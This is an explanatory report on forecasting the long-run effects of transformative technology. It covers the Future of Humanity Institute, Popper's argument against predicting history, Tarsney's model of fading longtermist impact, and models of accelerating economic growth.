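# Forecasting the Long-Run Effects of Transformative Technology: Methods, Limits and the Work of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

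## What long-run technology forecasting is, and what the Future of Humanity Institute was

Long-run technology forecasting is the attempt to predict, decades ahead, which technologies people will build and how they will affect society. Economists, historians, engineers and philosophers practise it, using quite different methods. In recent years much of the debate has been about artificial intelligence (AI). The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a small research group at the University of Oxford that ran from 2005 to 2024, used or helped to develop most of the methods, so many of the examples in this report come from its work.

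### Three different questions

A forecast about AI may concern when a capability will arrive, how it will affect society, or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. People switch between these questions in conversation, but each calls for different evidence.

Some forecasts estimate when a technology will arrive. In a 1997 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later founded FHI, estimated that enough computing power for human-level AI would become available between 2004 and 2024. He combined the trend in computer hardware with a guess at how much computing a human brain does. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history of the institute by Anders Sandberg (2024), notes that the results of such forecasts depend on the guess about the brain, and that they may fail if better algorithms change how much hardware is needed. Even a perfect estimate would have covered only when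 the hardware would be available, not how human-level AI would affect wages, wars or governments.

That second matter needs evidence about societies. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an essay for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Niall Kishtainy (2025) argues that AI may prove as transformative as steam or electricity, but that history suggests its full economic impact will take time. The length of the wait and the size of the impact depend on how people reorganise work, who gets the gains, and what governments choose to do. A forecaster could therefore predict the exact year of an invention and still be badly wrong about its effects over the following decade.

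Sandberg describes a 2017 survey by the researcher Katja Grace in which AI experts expected human-level AI within a few decades and put a non-trivial probability on extremely bad outcomes, including human extinction. People who build AI systems know something about how fast those systems are improving, but it is much less clear that they have any special knowledge of how civilisations end.

### The basic terms

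*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser 2019), a study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, counts a forecast as long-range if it is about events at least ten years ahead. There is no generally agreed definition, according to the *Long-range forecasting* entry on the EA Forum (the forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good). At a range of ten years, a forecaster who wants to learn from her mistakes has time in her career for perhaps four rounds of making forecasts and checking the results.

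A transformative technology is one whose effects on society are comparable in size to those of the agricultural or industrial revolutions. This follows a 2016 definition of transformative AI by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) includes a table of other definitions, which differ considerably. One requires AI to replace humans in at least half of economically useful work, a share that someone could in principle measure. Another, from the political scientist Allan Dafoe, requires only that AI could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power.

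Karnofsky defines transformative AI only by its effects and leaves open what the machine is or can do. A date for transformative AI therefore depends on both when the capability arrives and whether society then changes that much. Two forecasters could agree about every technical milestone and still give dates twenty years apart because they disagree about how fast firms adopt new tools.

Economists use a related term, general purpose technology, for one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, such as steam power or electricity. The term is less demanding than "transformative technology", because a technology can meet it without changing society as much as the move from foraging to farming did.

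Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, calls a risk existential if it could bring Earth's intelligent life to a premature end, or drastically and permanently destroy that life's potential to develop well. The word "premature" matters because, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will go extinct eventually, whatever anyone does, if only from the heat death of the universe, so the worry cannot be extinction as such. Extinction is also only one of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk. In the other three, humanity survives but never reaches a mature level of technology, perhaps because a stable world regime blocks further invention; reaches it in an irremediably bad form; or reaches it in good shape and then ruins its prospects.

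A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity survives and recovers. Bostrom sorts risks by severity and by scope (how many people they affect, over how many generations). Existential risks are at the high end of both, with crushing harm to all or almost all future generations. His earlier paper *Existential Risks* (2002) gives a world war with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as examples of catastrophes that are not existential. Both would be horrible, but humanity could eventually recover.

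Existential risks are harder to forecast than global catastrophic risks because the forecaster must estimate both the chance of an event and what would happen in all the centuries afterwards, in particular whether the survivors would rebuild. Bostrom expects that civilisation would eventually rebuild even after a complete collapse, and holds that anyone who claims otherwise should explain why recovery would fail.

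### Judging from similar cases, and from how the thing works

A forecaster can estimate how long a new railway will take to build by looking up how long other railways took. The other railways are the reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster treats as similar to the current one, and their average construction time is the base rate. Muehlhauser holds that it is often best to start from a base rate when one is available. The method takes little work and guards against the enthusiasm of people who have studied one project too closely.

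It is hard to choose a reference class for AI. Ben Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, considers two. If AI belongs with the general purpose technologies, history suggests that it will bring broad economic, military and political change, but that frictions will make this change gradual and staggered. If AI ends up supplanting human labour in most domains, Garfinkel thinks the closest analogues are the Neolithic Revolution (the beginning of farming) and the Industrial Revolution, and the change would be unusually profound. The choice of class affects how one would plan, and it already matters in politics. A report by RAND, the American policy research organisation, notes that people are using claims about what AI is "like" to justify proposals for governing it.

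The other way of forecasting starts from the technology itself. Its purest form is exploratory engineering, which Sandberg describes as using standard physics and engineering to describe a technology that does not exist and may never exist, but whose properties one could be fairly confident of if it did. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, pioneered the method. It gives a lower bound on what such a device could do, but does not show whether or when anyone will build one.

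The economist Robin Hanson also reasoned this way about effects in *The Age of Em* (2016). He took whole brain emulation (running a mind in software by scanning a brain in detail and simulating it) as given, and used standard economic and sociological assumptions to work out what kind of society would result. This method lets a forecaster study situations that have no precedent, but every step depends on the one before, and there is no base rate to check the conclusion against.

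In practice, forecasts often mix the two approaches. Bostrom's 1997 hardware estimate extrapolated a historical trend to a target derived from reasoning about brains. Garfinkel's choice of reference class depends on whether AI will supplant human labour in most domains, which depends on what AI systems turn out to be able to do, and the history of steam engines can't settle that. An appeal to history therefore often relies on an unstated theory of the technology, and that theory is usually the part worth debating.

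### Why this is harder than forecasting the weather

Forecasters of transformative technology lack nearly all the advantages that weather and election forecasters have. A meteorologist who forecasts rain for tomorrow has decades of daily records to work from and will know by tomorrow night whether she was right. People agree on what counts as rain, and her forecast doesn't affect whether it falls. Elections are harder to forecast because they are rarer and a published forecast may sway some voters, but they still have a fixed date and an official count.

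These forecasts have very few precedents to draw on. The only two for change on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions are those revolutions themselves, which are already in the definition. Human extinction can have no precedent, because no one would survive to study it. Bostrom takes some comfort from humanity's survival of natural hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years. But humanity has no such record with the risks that people are now creating, among which he counts advanced biotechnology and machine intelligence. He reports that those who have examined the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 percent, and he adds that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment.

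Long-range forecasters get feedback late or never. Muehlhauser observes that the designers of a good experiment on long-range forecasting would have to wait ten years or more for each result. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with the most high-profile past exercises ever went back to check the forecasts. The problem is worse for existential risk. If a forecaster gives a 15 percent chance of existential catastrophe this century and none occurs, the outcome hardly counts against her, because she thought it was likely. If a catastrophe does occur, there may be no one left to credit her forecast.

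Old forecasts are often worded too loosely to score. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 forecast that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It is unclear whether a chess program would count, or a machine that did well on IQ tests and could do nothing else. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is much easier to score, because one can look up the figure. Many old forecasts also come with no degree of confidence, or with only a word like "possibly". Without numbers, nobody can assess calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who is right half the time is well calibrated if she claimed 50 percent confidence, but badly overconfident if she claimed 90 percent.

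More precise definitions would help, but a question made precise enough to score may no longer be the one anyone wanted answered. In *Broad timelines*, a discussion on the EA Forum about when transformative AI will arrive, one participant complains that vague milestones become markedly less useful as they get close. Someone replying concedes the vagueness but fairly points out that the reason for forecasting transformative AI is to know by when people must have solved certain safety problems, and that no precise, verifiable milestone seems to represent that deadline.

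Finally, a forecast can change what it predicts. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) warned that machines far cleverer than people could destroy humanity. The journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, records that Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it in public, that Sam Altman called it the best thing he had seen on AI risk, and that Musk then gave the first major funding for work on AI safety. In 2015 Musk and Altman helped found OpenAI, which became one of the leading AI developers. The book may have made a catastrophe less likely by attracting money for safety research, but it may also have sped up the technology it warned about. Nobody can check, because nobody can observe the same decade without the book. A warning that prevents a catastrophe will also look like a false alarm afterwards, because the catastrophe it predicted didn't happen.

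### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 within Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, initially for only three years. Its funding came from James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur who had become a futurist and then a philanthropist. According to Ough, Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million that year, then the largest gift in its history, and a small portion of it paid for FHI. The money came through the James Martin 21st Century School, later the Oxford Martin School, a group of interdisciplinary institutes. Most of these worked on specific topics, while FHI's job was to look ahead for long-term, overarching issues. On its first website, in October 2005, FHI stated its aim of becoming "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects". In its early years it had three salaried researchers besides the director.

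Sandberg recalls that three main interests took shape in those years. One was technologies that could fundamentally change the human condition, beginning with drugs and other means of enhancing human abilities. The others were global catastrophic and existential risk, and methods for thinking well about such uncertain matters. All three involved forecasting. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Archived Papers* open with a 2008 survey on global catastrophic risks and include a 2011 survey on machine intelligence.

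Sandberg, one of the first hires, arrived in January 2006 and worked on almost everything, but most of all on whole brain emulation. Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher, wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk for general readers. Stuart Armstrong joined as an AI safety researcher, and Drexler came in 2011. Hanson was a research associate, based elsewhere, and an early proponent of prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. Dafoe arrived in 2017 to set up an AI governance programme, where Garfinkel also worked. Much of what outsiders know about FHI comes from Sandberg, who warns that his account "will not be unbiased". Ough's article is more independent, though it appeared in a magazine that takes money from Open Philanthropy, FHI's biggest donor. FHI closed on 16 April 2024, after several years of friction with the Faculty of Philosophy.

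## Whether the long-run future can be predicted at all

In 1957 the philosopher Karl Popper claimed to have shown, on strictly logical grounds, that nobody can predict the course of history. If he was right in the broadest sense, much of FHI's work could not have succeeded. During a debate in 2020 and 2021, Vaden Masrani's *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* used Popper's argument against longtermism, the view that what people ought to do now depends mainly on how their actions may affect the far future.

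### Popper's argument

Popper argued against historicism, his name for the belief that the social sciences should predict history by finding the laws or trends behind it. His main example was Marxism, which he had accepted for a time. He came to see it as a trap in which people who believe science has shown communism to be inevitable feel a duty to help bring it about, and excuse the violence along the way.

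His argument, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical science of history that supports predictions as theoretical physics does.
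5. Therefore historicists are aiming at something they cannot have.

Knowledge clearly shapes history. The Cold War is hard to explain without nuclear weapons, which required nuclear physics. Popper argued that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". He called this claim the decisive step in his argument and thought it convincing in itself. Anyone who could write out a future theory in full would already have discovered it. Popper gave the full proof in *The Open Universe* and credited the technique to Alan Turing.

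The conclusion that nobody can predict history is stronger than the premises allow. The premises rule out predicting history only to the extent that it depends on future discoveries. Popper concedes this right after the five steps and also accepts predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions.

Predicting that someone will make a discovery doesn't require knowing what the discovery will contain. A doctor can expect a better malaria vaccine within twenty years without knowing its formula, and Popper's reasoning doesn't make that contradictory. But if she doesn't know how the vaccine will work, she has little to base the date on except how fast such research has gone before. So Popper gives a reason to expect forecasts of arrival dates to be poor, but he hasn't shown that they are impossible.

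### The replies from FHI

Max Daniel, a researcher at FHI, answered Masrani with the example of climate change. Planning for the climate of 2100 involves social, economic and technological developments that cannot be predicted if Popper's argument is right, yet few people conclude that governments should do nothing. Daniel granted that the arrival of dangerous AI may be harder to forecast than the climate, but held that the two problems "differ in degree but not in kind".

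Masrani replies that climate and AI forecasts do differ in kind, because climate forecasts rest on laws and AI forecasts only on trends. The physics by which carbon dioxide traps heat will still hold in 2100, just as gravity lets astronomers expect Halley's Comet in 2061. But a trend can stop, which is why a child who is one foot tall after a year and two feet tall after two years will not keep growing a foot a year until the age of fifty.

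He is right about laws and trends, but the distinction separates the two subjects less cleanly than he wants. No law of physics fixes how much carbon dioxide people will emit. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) describes how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change handled this and other uncertainties. It gave six scenarios based on different models and assumptions, with central estimates of warming by the end of the century that ranged from 1.8°C to 4.0°C. A climate forecast therefore depends partly on physical laws and partly on assumptions. Someone forecasting the effects of AI can also make assumptions, but has far fewer laws to rely on.

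In *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, Sandberg (2021) took the view that Popper's critique goes too far. He discussed which forms of prediction seem possible, and in what sense one can study the long-range future while still making claims that evidence could refute. Refutability was Popper's own test of whether a claim is scientific.

### What a forecaster can still say

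Conditional predictions are still possible, as Popper allowed. Daniel's example is that if Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) continued, computing power equal to a brain's would cost a certain sum by a certain year. Popper could not object to this, because it is nearly arithmetic. It leaves open whether the trend will continue and what people would do with the computer. A conditional prediction is much more useful when a tested theory connects the "if" to the "then", as physics connects emissions to warming.

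Predictions from physical limits also hold over the long run, unless new discoveries overturn well-tested physics. For example, in roughly 500 million years the Sun will make Earth too hot for complex life as we know it. Exploratory engineering relies on the same kind of knowledge. Such results set bounds on what can happen, but the bounds are usually too wide to help much in predicting the next century.

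Trends are less secure. *The Population Bomb* and *The Limits to Growth*, two bestsellers of the late 1960s and early 1970s, extrapolated population and resource use and predicted mass starvation by the 1980s or 1990s. Daniel takes the failed predictions as a warning against planning around only the parts of the future that look well defined. Masrani blames the habit of treating trends as laws. That seems to me the better diagnosis, because the starvation forecasts depended on the trends continuing.

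*An Apologia for Theoretical History* (1997) proposes a middle course in which historians should give up on universal laws, look for regularities that hold in particular circumstances, and find the boundaries within which a trend operates. A forecaster who follows this advice has to explain what keeps a trend going and what would end it, even for the growth curves that some people treat as a law of history.

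Finally, some outcomes may be predictable because many different paths lead to them. Bostrom compares this to a traveller whose position can't be predicted one hour into a journey, but who will certainly have reached her destination after five. Humanity has no set destination, so a forecaster needs some argument that its many possible paths converge.

### Bostrom's forecast without dates

Bostrom bases his argument for convergence on the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Research funding can change which capabilities come first, but he expects the neglected ones to arrive too, once better instruments and understanding have made them easy to develop. If the conjecture is right, a forecaster could use exploratory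 engineering to find out which technologies are possible, and conclude that people will one day have the capabilities they offer. Bostrom thinks it is often hard to predict how people will use them.

The conjecture applies only if research doesn't stop for good, so a permanent stop wouldn't make it false. Bostrom gives two ways it could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might continue research indefinitely and still never develop some technology that was within their reach.

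Nobody could observe either failure. If a technology has not appeared, a believer can always reply that it will come later. The conjecture is more useful as a way of assigning the burden of proof. Bostrom asks sceptics whether they doubt that a technology is feasible at all or only that it will come soon, and whether they would still doubt it given 10,000 years.

Popper's point about future knowledge also applies to the list of possible technologies, which may omit the ones that turn out to matter most. Bostrom admits that nobody can foresee every possible technology, and notes that people thought of many of the gravest existential risks only in recent decades.

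Bostrom also sorts humanity's long-run futures into four families. In extinction, humanity dies out and leaves no successor. In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. In a plateau, technology levels off at or not far above its present level. Posthumanity is his term for a radically changed human condition, for instance in population size, life expectancy or people's control over their own experience. It need not involve altering human biology, and it could come suddenly or gradually.

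Almost any future fits somewhere in this scheme, so the scheme predicts little. But Bostrom also claims that recurrent collapse and plateau become less likely the longer the period one considers. Endless collapse would require a cause powerful enough to bring down every advanced civilisation, including those that see it coming, but never powerful enough to kill everyone. If each cycle had a 5 percent chance of ending in extinction or lasting escape, the chance of the pattern continuing through 50 cycles would be 0.95^50, or about 8 percent. However, Bostrom notes that the pattern could last if the chance of either outcome shrank quickly enough from cycle to cycle.

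A permanent plateau would also need an unusual cause. Bostrom sees no physical law that would impose one. Technical difficulty could cause a plateau only if it blocked biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI alike, and a decision to stop would have to bind every country and underground movement for tens of thousands of years. He allows that a very stable political system with strong powers of surveillance might enforce such a decision, and this is the weakest point in his case against a plateau.

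These forecasts differ in how easily events could refute them:

- Extinction within 100,000 years, the period Bostrom uses for illustration, is false if anyone is still alive at the end of it.
- Recurrent collapse is false if one civilisation rises and never falls again, or if humanity dies out.
- A plateau is false as soon as technology fundamentally changes the human condition.
- Eventual posthumanity is false if humanity dies out first or development stops for good, but no finite wait could prove that a halt was permanent.

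### How quickly the effects of an action fade

Longtermists want to influence the far future as well as foresee it, but their influence may fade long before then. Christian Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) models this and compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 healthy years of life, while research on pandemics might make human extinction very slightly less likely.

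Even if the research saves humanity, later events can cancel the benefit. Humanity might die out in another catastrophe. Or another intelligent species might have evolved to take humanity's place if it had died out the first time. Either way, the grant makes no difference from then on. If such events occur at an average rate of r per year, the chance that none has occurred after t years is e^(-rt).

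Tarsney measures time from a point 1,000 years from now. With r = 0.01, the chance that the effect persists is e^(-1), or 37 percent, after 100 years, and e^(-5), or 0.7 percent, after 500. With r = 0.0001, the chance is still 95 percent after 500 years.

To value the grant, he multiplies this chance by what is at stake in each year, adds up the results, and multiplies the total by the grant's effect on humanity's chance of surviving the next 1,000 years. He puts that effect at 2 in 100 trillion, a deliberately low figure. To get it, he assumes that all human labour over the period could improve the odds by one percentage point, and credits the grant with its share.

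If humanity stays on Earth, six billion healthy years of life are at stake each year, so the grant gains 0.00012 of a year of life, on average, for every year its effect lasts. The effect would have to last about 83 million years to match the health programmes. An effect lasts 1/r years on average, so the grant does better only if r is below about 0.000000012.

If humanity settles other stars, the number of settled stars grows roughly with the cube of time, and r need only be below about 0.000135. Distant years then add so much value that a tenfold cut in r can multiply the grant's value by 10,000. The table shows Tarsney's results, with the value of the health programmes set at 1.

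| Cancelling events per year | Grant's value if humanity settles the stars | Grant's value if humanity stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |
| 0.0001 | 3.3 | 0.00012 |
| 0.000001 | 47 million | 0.012 |
| 0.00000001 | 450 billion | 1.2 |

A rate of 0.000135 a year is about 1.3 percent per century. Bostrom reported estimates of 10 to 20 percent for existential risk this century, which are around ten times as high. If the risk stayed at that level permanently, the health programmes would do much more expected good on these figures, even if the calculation includes space settlement. A longtermist who thinks this century is very dangerous must therefore believe that later ones will be much safer, or that $1 million reduces the risk far more than Tarsney assumes.

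The second belief is not absurd. If the grant cut the risk by one in ten billion, and life in the solar system came to hold a hundred times as much value as today, the threshold for an Earth-bound humanity would rise to 0.006 a year, or about 45 percent per century. So the conclusion can change depending on inputs that nobody has measured. Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts for more than a century ahead.

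The model also assumes that the donor has correctly judged whether the effect will be good or bad. That is a lot to assume, as the uncertain effect of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* shows. If the donor is wrong, a longer-lasting effect will do more harm.

### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

Tarsney does not settle on a value for r, but argues that a donor who is unsure should average over the possibilities. The largest benefits then account for most of the average. Suppose she thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that humanity will settle the stars and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance that r is one in a million or lower. She then has a one-in-a-million chance that a grant is worth 47 million times as much as the health programmes, so on average it is worth about 47 times as much. If she adds a one-in-a-million chance that future people will use the energy of whole stars to simulate vast numbers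 of happy minds, the grant is worth about 160 billion times as much on average.

Many people suspect that expected-value reasoning goes wrong when tiny chances of astronomical payoffs determine what to do, which philosophers call fanaticism. Tarsney estimates that the advantage of a typical longtermist project could depend on a combination of assumptions with a probability of one in a billion billion or less. With more optimistic inputs, that probability might be about one in 100 million. He concludes that the difficulty of prediction is a serious problem for longtermism, but not a fatal one if one accepts either some optimistic claims about the future or gambles of this kind.

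Even the tiny probabilities are open to dispute. One anonymous reviewer suggested that the chance of the simulated minds, or of ships travelling at 80 percent of the speed of light, might be as low as 10^(-1000), which would make those payoffs negligible. Tarsney thinks such a low figure is overconfident, but he concedes that his own figures are partly subjective.

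## Extrapolating the history of economic growth

Output per person in the industrial countries has grown at a fairly steady rate for about a century, and a forecaster who looks only at that century will expect that rate to continue. Over a longer period, growth has sped up enormously. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double, using estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong. The first doubling after the year 0 took about 1,000 years, and the next ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The 15-year doubling ended in 1975, and the next took 20 years.

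Researchers who extrapolate from the longer record disagree about whether growth sped up in a few jumps or continuously.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised until December 2000) models history as a few long periods of steady growth, each far faster than the one before. Its data are 54 estimates of world output over two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so DeLong had inferred it from population estimates, using the fact that consumption per person stayed roughly constant for most of history. For the period before 10,000 BCE, Hanson substituted newer population estimates based largely on genetic evidence.

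Each mode in the model is an exponential curve with its own doubling time. Hanson combined an old mode with output x and a new one with output y using the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). The larger a is, the more abruptly the economy switches to the faster mode. The best fit gave a = 2.4 for the arrival of farming and only 0.094 for industry. Hanson found this plausible, since farmers competed with hunters for land, whereas farming and industry helped each other grow.

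| Mode | Doubling time | Date it became the largest part of output | Speed relative to the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | about 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | about 144 times |

The doubling time of 6.3 years for industry looks wrong, because the world economy was doubling only about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. He explained that the world was still in the middle of a slow transition and that growth had further to rise. Doubling every 6.3 years means growing by nearly 12 percent a year, and the world economy has not moved towards that rate since. It took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

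Hanson estimated the speed of a next mode by assuming that the next jump would be about as large as the earlier ones. Dividing 6.3 years by 144 gives 2.3 weeks, and dividing it by 246 gives 1.3 weeks. He got a third estimate, 2.1 weeks, by counting the evolution of larger animal brains as the mode before hunting.

To estimate the date of the next jump, he assumed that each mode multiplies output by a similar amount before the next one arrives. Output had doubled 8.9 times during the hunting mode and 7.6 times during the farming mode. Industry had already passed both figures, so this method put the next jump in 1976 or 1996. When he counted only the doublings that occurred while a mode dominated the economy, he got 2067 or 2075.

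Hanson checked the method by refitting the model with data only up to 1900. The doubling time for industry barely changed, but the date of the transition moved from 2020 to 2060, and the model predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, when it grew 37-fold. He concluded that the estimates of timing were less reliable than those of speed. The estimates of speed are also less certain than this test suggests. A simpler version of the model, which adds four exponential curves together, predicted twentieth-century growth much better, at 35-fold, and it gives next doubling times that range from under three weeks to four years.

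In the abstract of the December 2000 version, Hanson claimed only that the record "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within the next century. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998) modelled the supply of and demand for investment, and put the start of very fast growth about a century and a half away. Hanson later restated the forecast from growth modes in *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, in a form that events could refute. He expects a change within a century or so that lasts less than five years, after which the economy will double every month or faster.

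In the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave Hanson's three doubling times and calculated that another jump of similar size would have the world economy doubling about every two weeks. But he added that the case for taking machine intelligence seriously need not rest on extrapolating past growth. That was wise, because the forecast generalises from two jumps, or three if one includes the earlier growth in brain size.

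### Growth that speeds itself up

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed a model in which growth accelerates continuously. He found that over a million years the growth rate of the human population had been roughly proportional to its size. David Roodman did something similar for economic output in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), an essay for Open Philanthropy. Leaving out random shocks, their models have the same form:

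g = s·y^B

Here y is the size of the population or economy, g is its growth rate, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to size. If B is 0, the growth rate never changes and growth is exponential. If B is 1, as Kremer found, the growth rate doubles whenever y doubles. Roodman estimated a B of about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BCE, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by a little under half.

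Whenever B is above 0, growth in this model is superexponential and y becomes infinite on a definite date. Because g varies as y to the power B, the growth rate of g is B times the growth rate of y, or B·g. So g rises by B·g² per year, and its reciprocal, 1/g, falls by B per year. If growth today is g0, then after t years:

1/g = 1/g0 − B·t

The growth rate becomes infinite when the right-hand side reaches zero, which happens at:

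t* = 1/(B·g0)

If growth starts at 3 percent a year and B = 0.55, t* is 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. With B = 1 it is about 33 years. In the 61-year case, output would double in 19 years, again in 13, then in 9 and then in 6, and infinitely many more doublings would follow in the remaining 13 years. At a constant 3 percent, output would double every 23 years.

History is less smooth than this, so Roodman added random shocks to represent events such as the Black Death. He then simulated thousands of alternative histories starting in 10,000 BCE. In a sample of twenty, one economy exploded by 3000 BCE and others still had not by 5000 CE. When he started the simulations from actual output in 2019, the median date of the explosion was 2047, with a 95 percent range of plus or minus 16 years.

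That is much sooner than 61 years because the curve that best fits twelve thousand years of data implies much faster growth than the recent rate. In the simple formula, an explosion 28 years after 2019 requires growth of about 6.5 percent a year in 2019, when the actual rate was under 4 percent.

Roodman also tested how well the model predicts each observation from the ones before it. World output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations based on data up to 1700, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high. The last four observations, all since 1990, were surprisingly low. If the model were right, high and low results would be mixed at random. The model therefore misses both the suddenness of the industrial revolution and the recent slowdown. Its narrow range of dates around 2047 also does not account for the chance that the model is wrong.

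### Why nobody expects infinite output

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They seem to have chosen the day as a joke. Population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

The infinity comes from treating growth as a continuous process in which every gain immediately helps to produce the next. Roodman points out that real innovations take time to spread, and that with any such delay, output gets very large but stays finite. He also ran a simulation in which production uses up natural resources, and output shot up and then collapsed. He reads the infinity as a sign that the model stops being accurate somewhere on the way up, because something it leaves out becomes important.

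Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that when improvements come in separate rounds, growth can become infinite by some date only if the rounds keep getting shorter, quickly enough that their total length is finite. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many can happen before any given date, so growth stays finite however much each round adds. Ord gives an old example in which AI programs do the research that makes computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The programs then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year and the third six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. In practice, no factory could start making new chips every few seconds, so at some point the rounds would stop getting shorter.

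Ord also shows that growth can accelerate for ever without becoming infinite, even with no delays, for instance if the growth rate rises with the logarithm of y instead of a power of y. Past acceleration therefore does not imply that growth will become infinite, and t* depends heavily on the choice of equation.

The power formula could still be useful over a few decades. With B = 0.55, growth that starts at 3 percent a year would reach about 9 percent after 40 years. The world as a whole has never sustained growth at that rate, but it is not impossible.

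### Did growth accelerate before the industrial revolution?

In 2020 Garfinkel criticised the continuous model for relying on poor data, smoothing over what may have been a single break around the industrial revolution, and failing to fit the slowdown since about 1960.

The data are poor. Estimates of output before 1800 are mostly estimates of population, and the *Atlas of World Population History*, the source of the most widely used population series, says "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Growth was so slow in ancient times that modest errors matter a great deal. If population doubled over a thousand years, but the estimate for the first year is twice the true figure, the estimates show no growth.

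The second objection is the most important. Suppose growth was low and irregular for thousands of years and then jumped once, in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. A forecaster who fitted g = s·y^B to the whole period would still find a positive B, because the economy was larger after the jump than before it. Distinguishing steady acceleration from a single break requires data from before the break, and those data are the worst. Garfinkel was also suspicious of a one-variable model that left out the changes in institutions, culture and energy use that economic historians usually emphasise.

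Few dispute the slowdown. Even AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which considers much faster growth possible, finds that growth over the last half-century has lagged far behind the long-run trend.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when the important question is whether B is above 0, because any positive B makes growth accelerate. Roodman's own estimate was only 0.55. Garfinkel accepted the point and said that, with accurate data, he would want the B fitted to the years 5000 BCE to 1700 CE to be not significantly below 0.5. Roodman conceded that growth may have sped up in episodes, and that with such bad data, elaborate statistics might add little to ordinary argument.

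Roodman was right about which values of B produce acceleration, but a positive B doesn't establish much about this century. If B were 0.1 and growth were 3 percent, the formula would put the infinity 333 years away. A positive B for the whole period also doesn't answer Garfinkel's second objection, because a single break would produce a positive B too. Garfinkel showed that nobody can use the premodern record to confirm steady acceleration, which leaves open whether growth will speed up again.

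If past growth came in jumps, another may follow. Garfinkel thought that someone fully convinced of the episodic view should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50 percent. Karnofsky similarly thinks, in *A note on historical economic growth* on his blog Cold Takes, that a series of distinct growth modes would weaken his case somewhat but still leave a good chance of explosive growth this century.

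The expected time until the next jump in growth depends on whether one measures history in years or in doublings of output. Two jumps in about ten thousand years imply roughly a 2 percent chance per century. Hanson counted doublings, and by that measure another jump is due within decades or even overdue. His choice makes sense if a larger economy makes a new mode of growth easier to find, so this estimate also depends on what causes growth.

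### More researchers, more ideas

The usual explanation for accelerating growth is that people can share an idea without using it up. A farmer who copies a better plough doesn't deprive the inventor of it. For most of history, better technology meant more food, more food meant more people, and more people had more ideas.

In a simple example from Roodman, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The economy can now invest four times as much, so in the next generation it adds four units of each input, raising each from 2 to 6. Output then rises ninefold, to 36. If technology improved only at a fixed rate, as in older growth models, growth would not accelerate like this.

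Part of this loop broke in the last century or so, because people in most of the world had fewer children as they grew richer, and extra output no longer produced many extra inventors. That could explain why growth stopped accelerating. AI might restore the loop, because a richer economy can build more computers, and better software can get more work out of each one.

Economists often describe research with an equation due to Charles Jones:

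dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If ideas get harder to find as technology advances, β is above 0, and the growth rate of A declines when the number of researchers is fixed.

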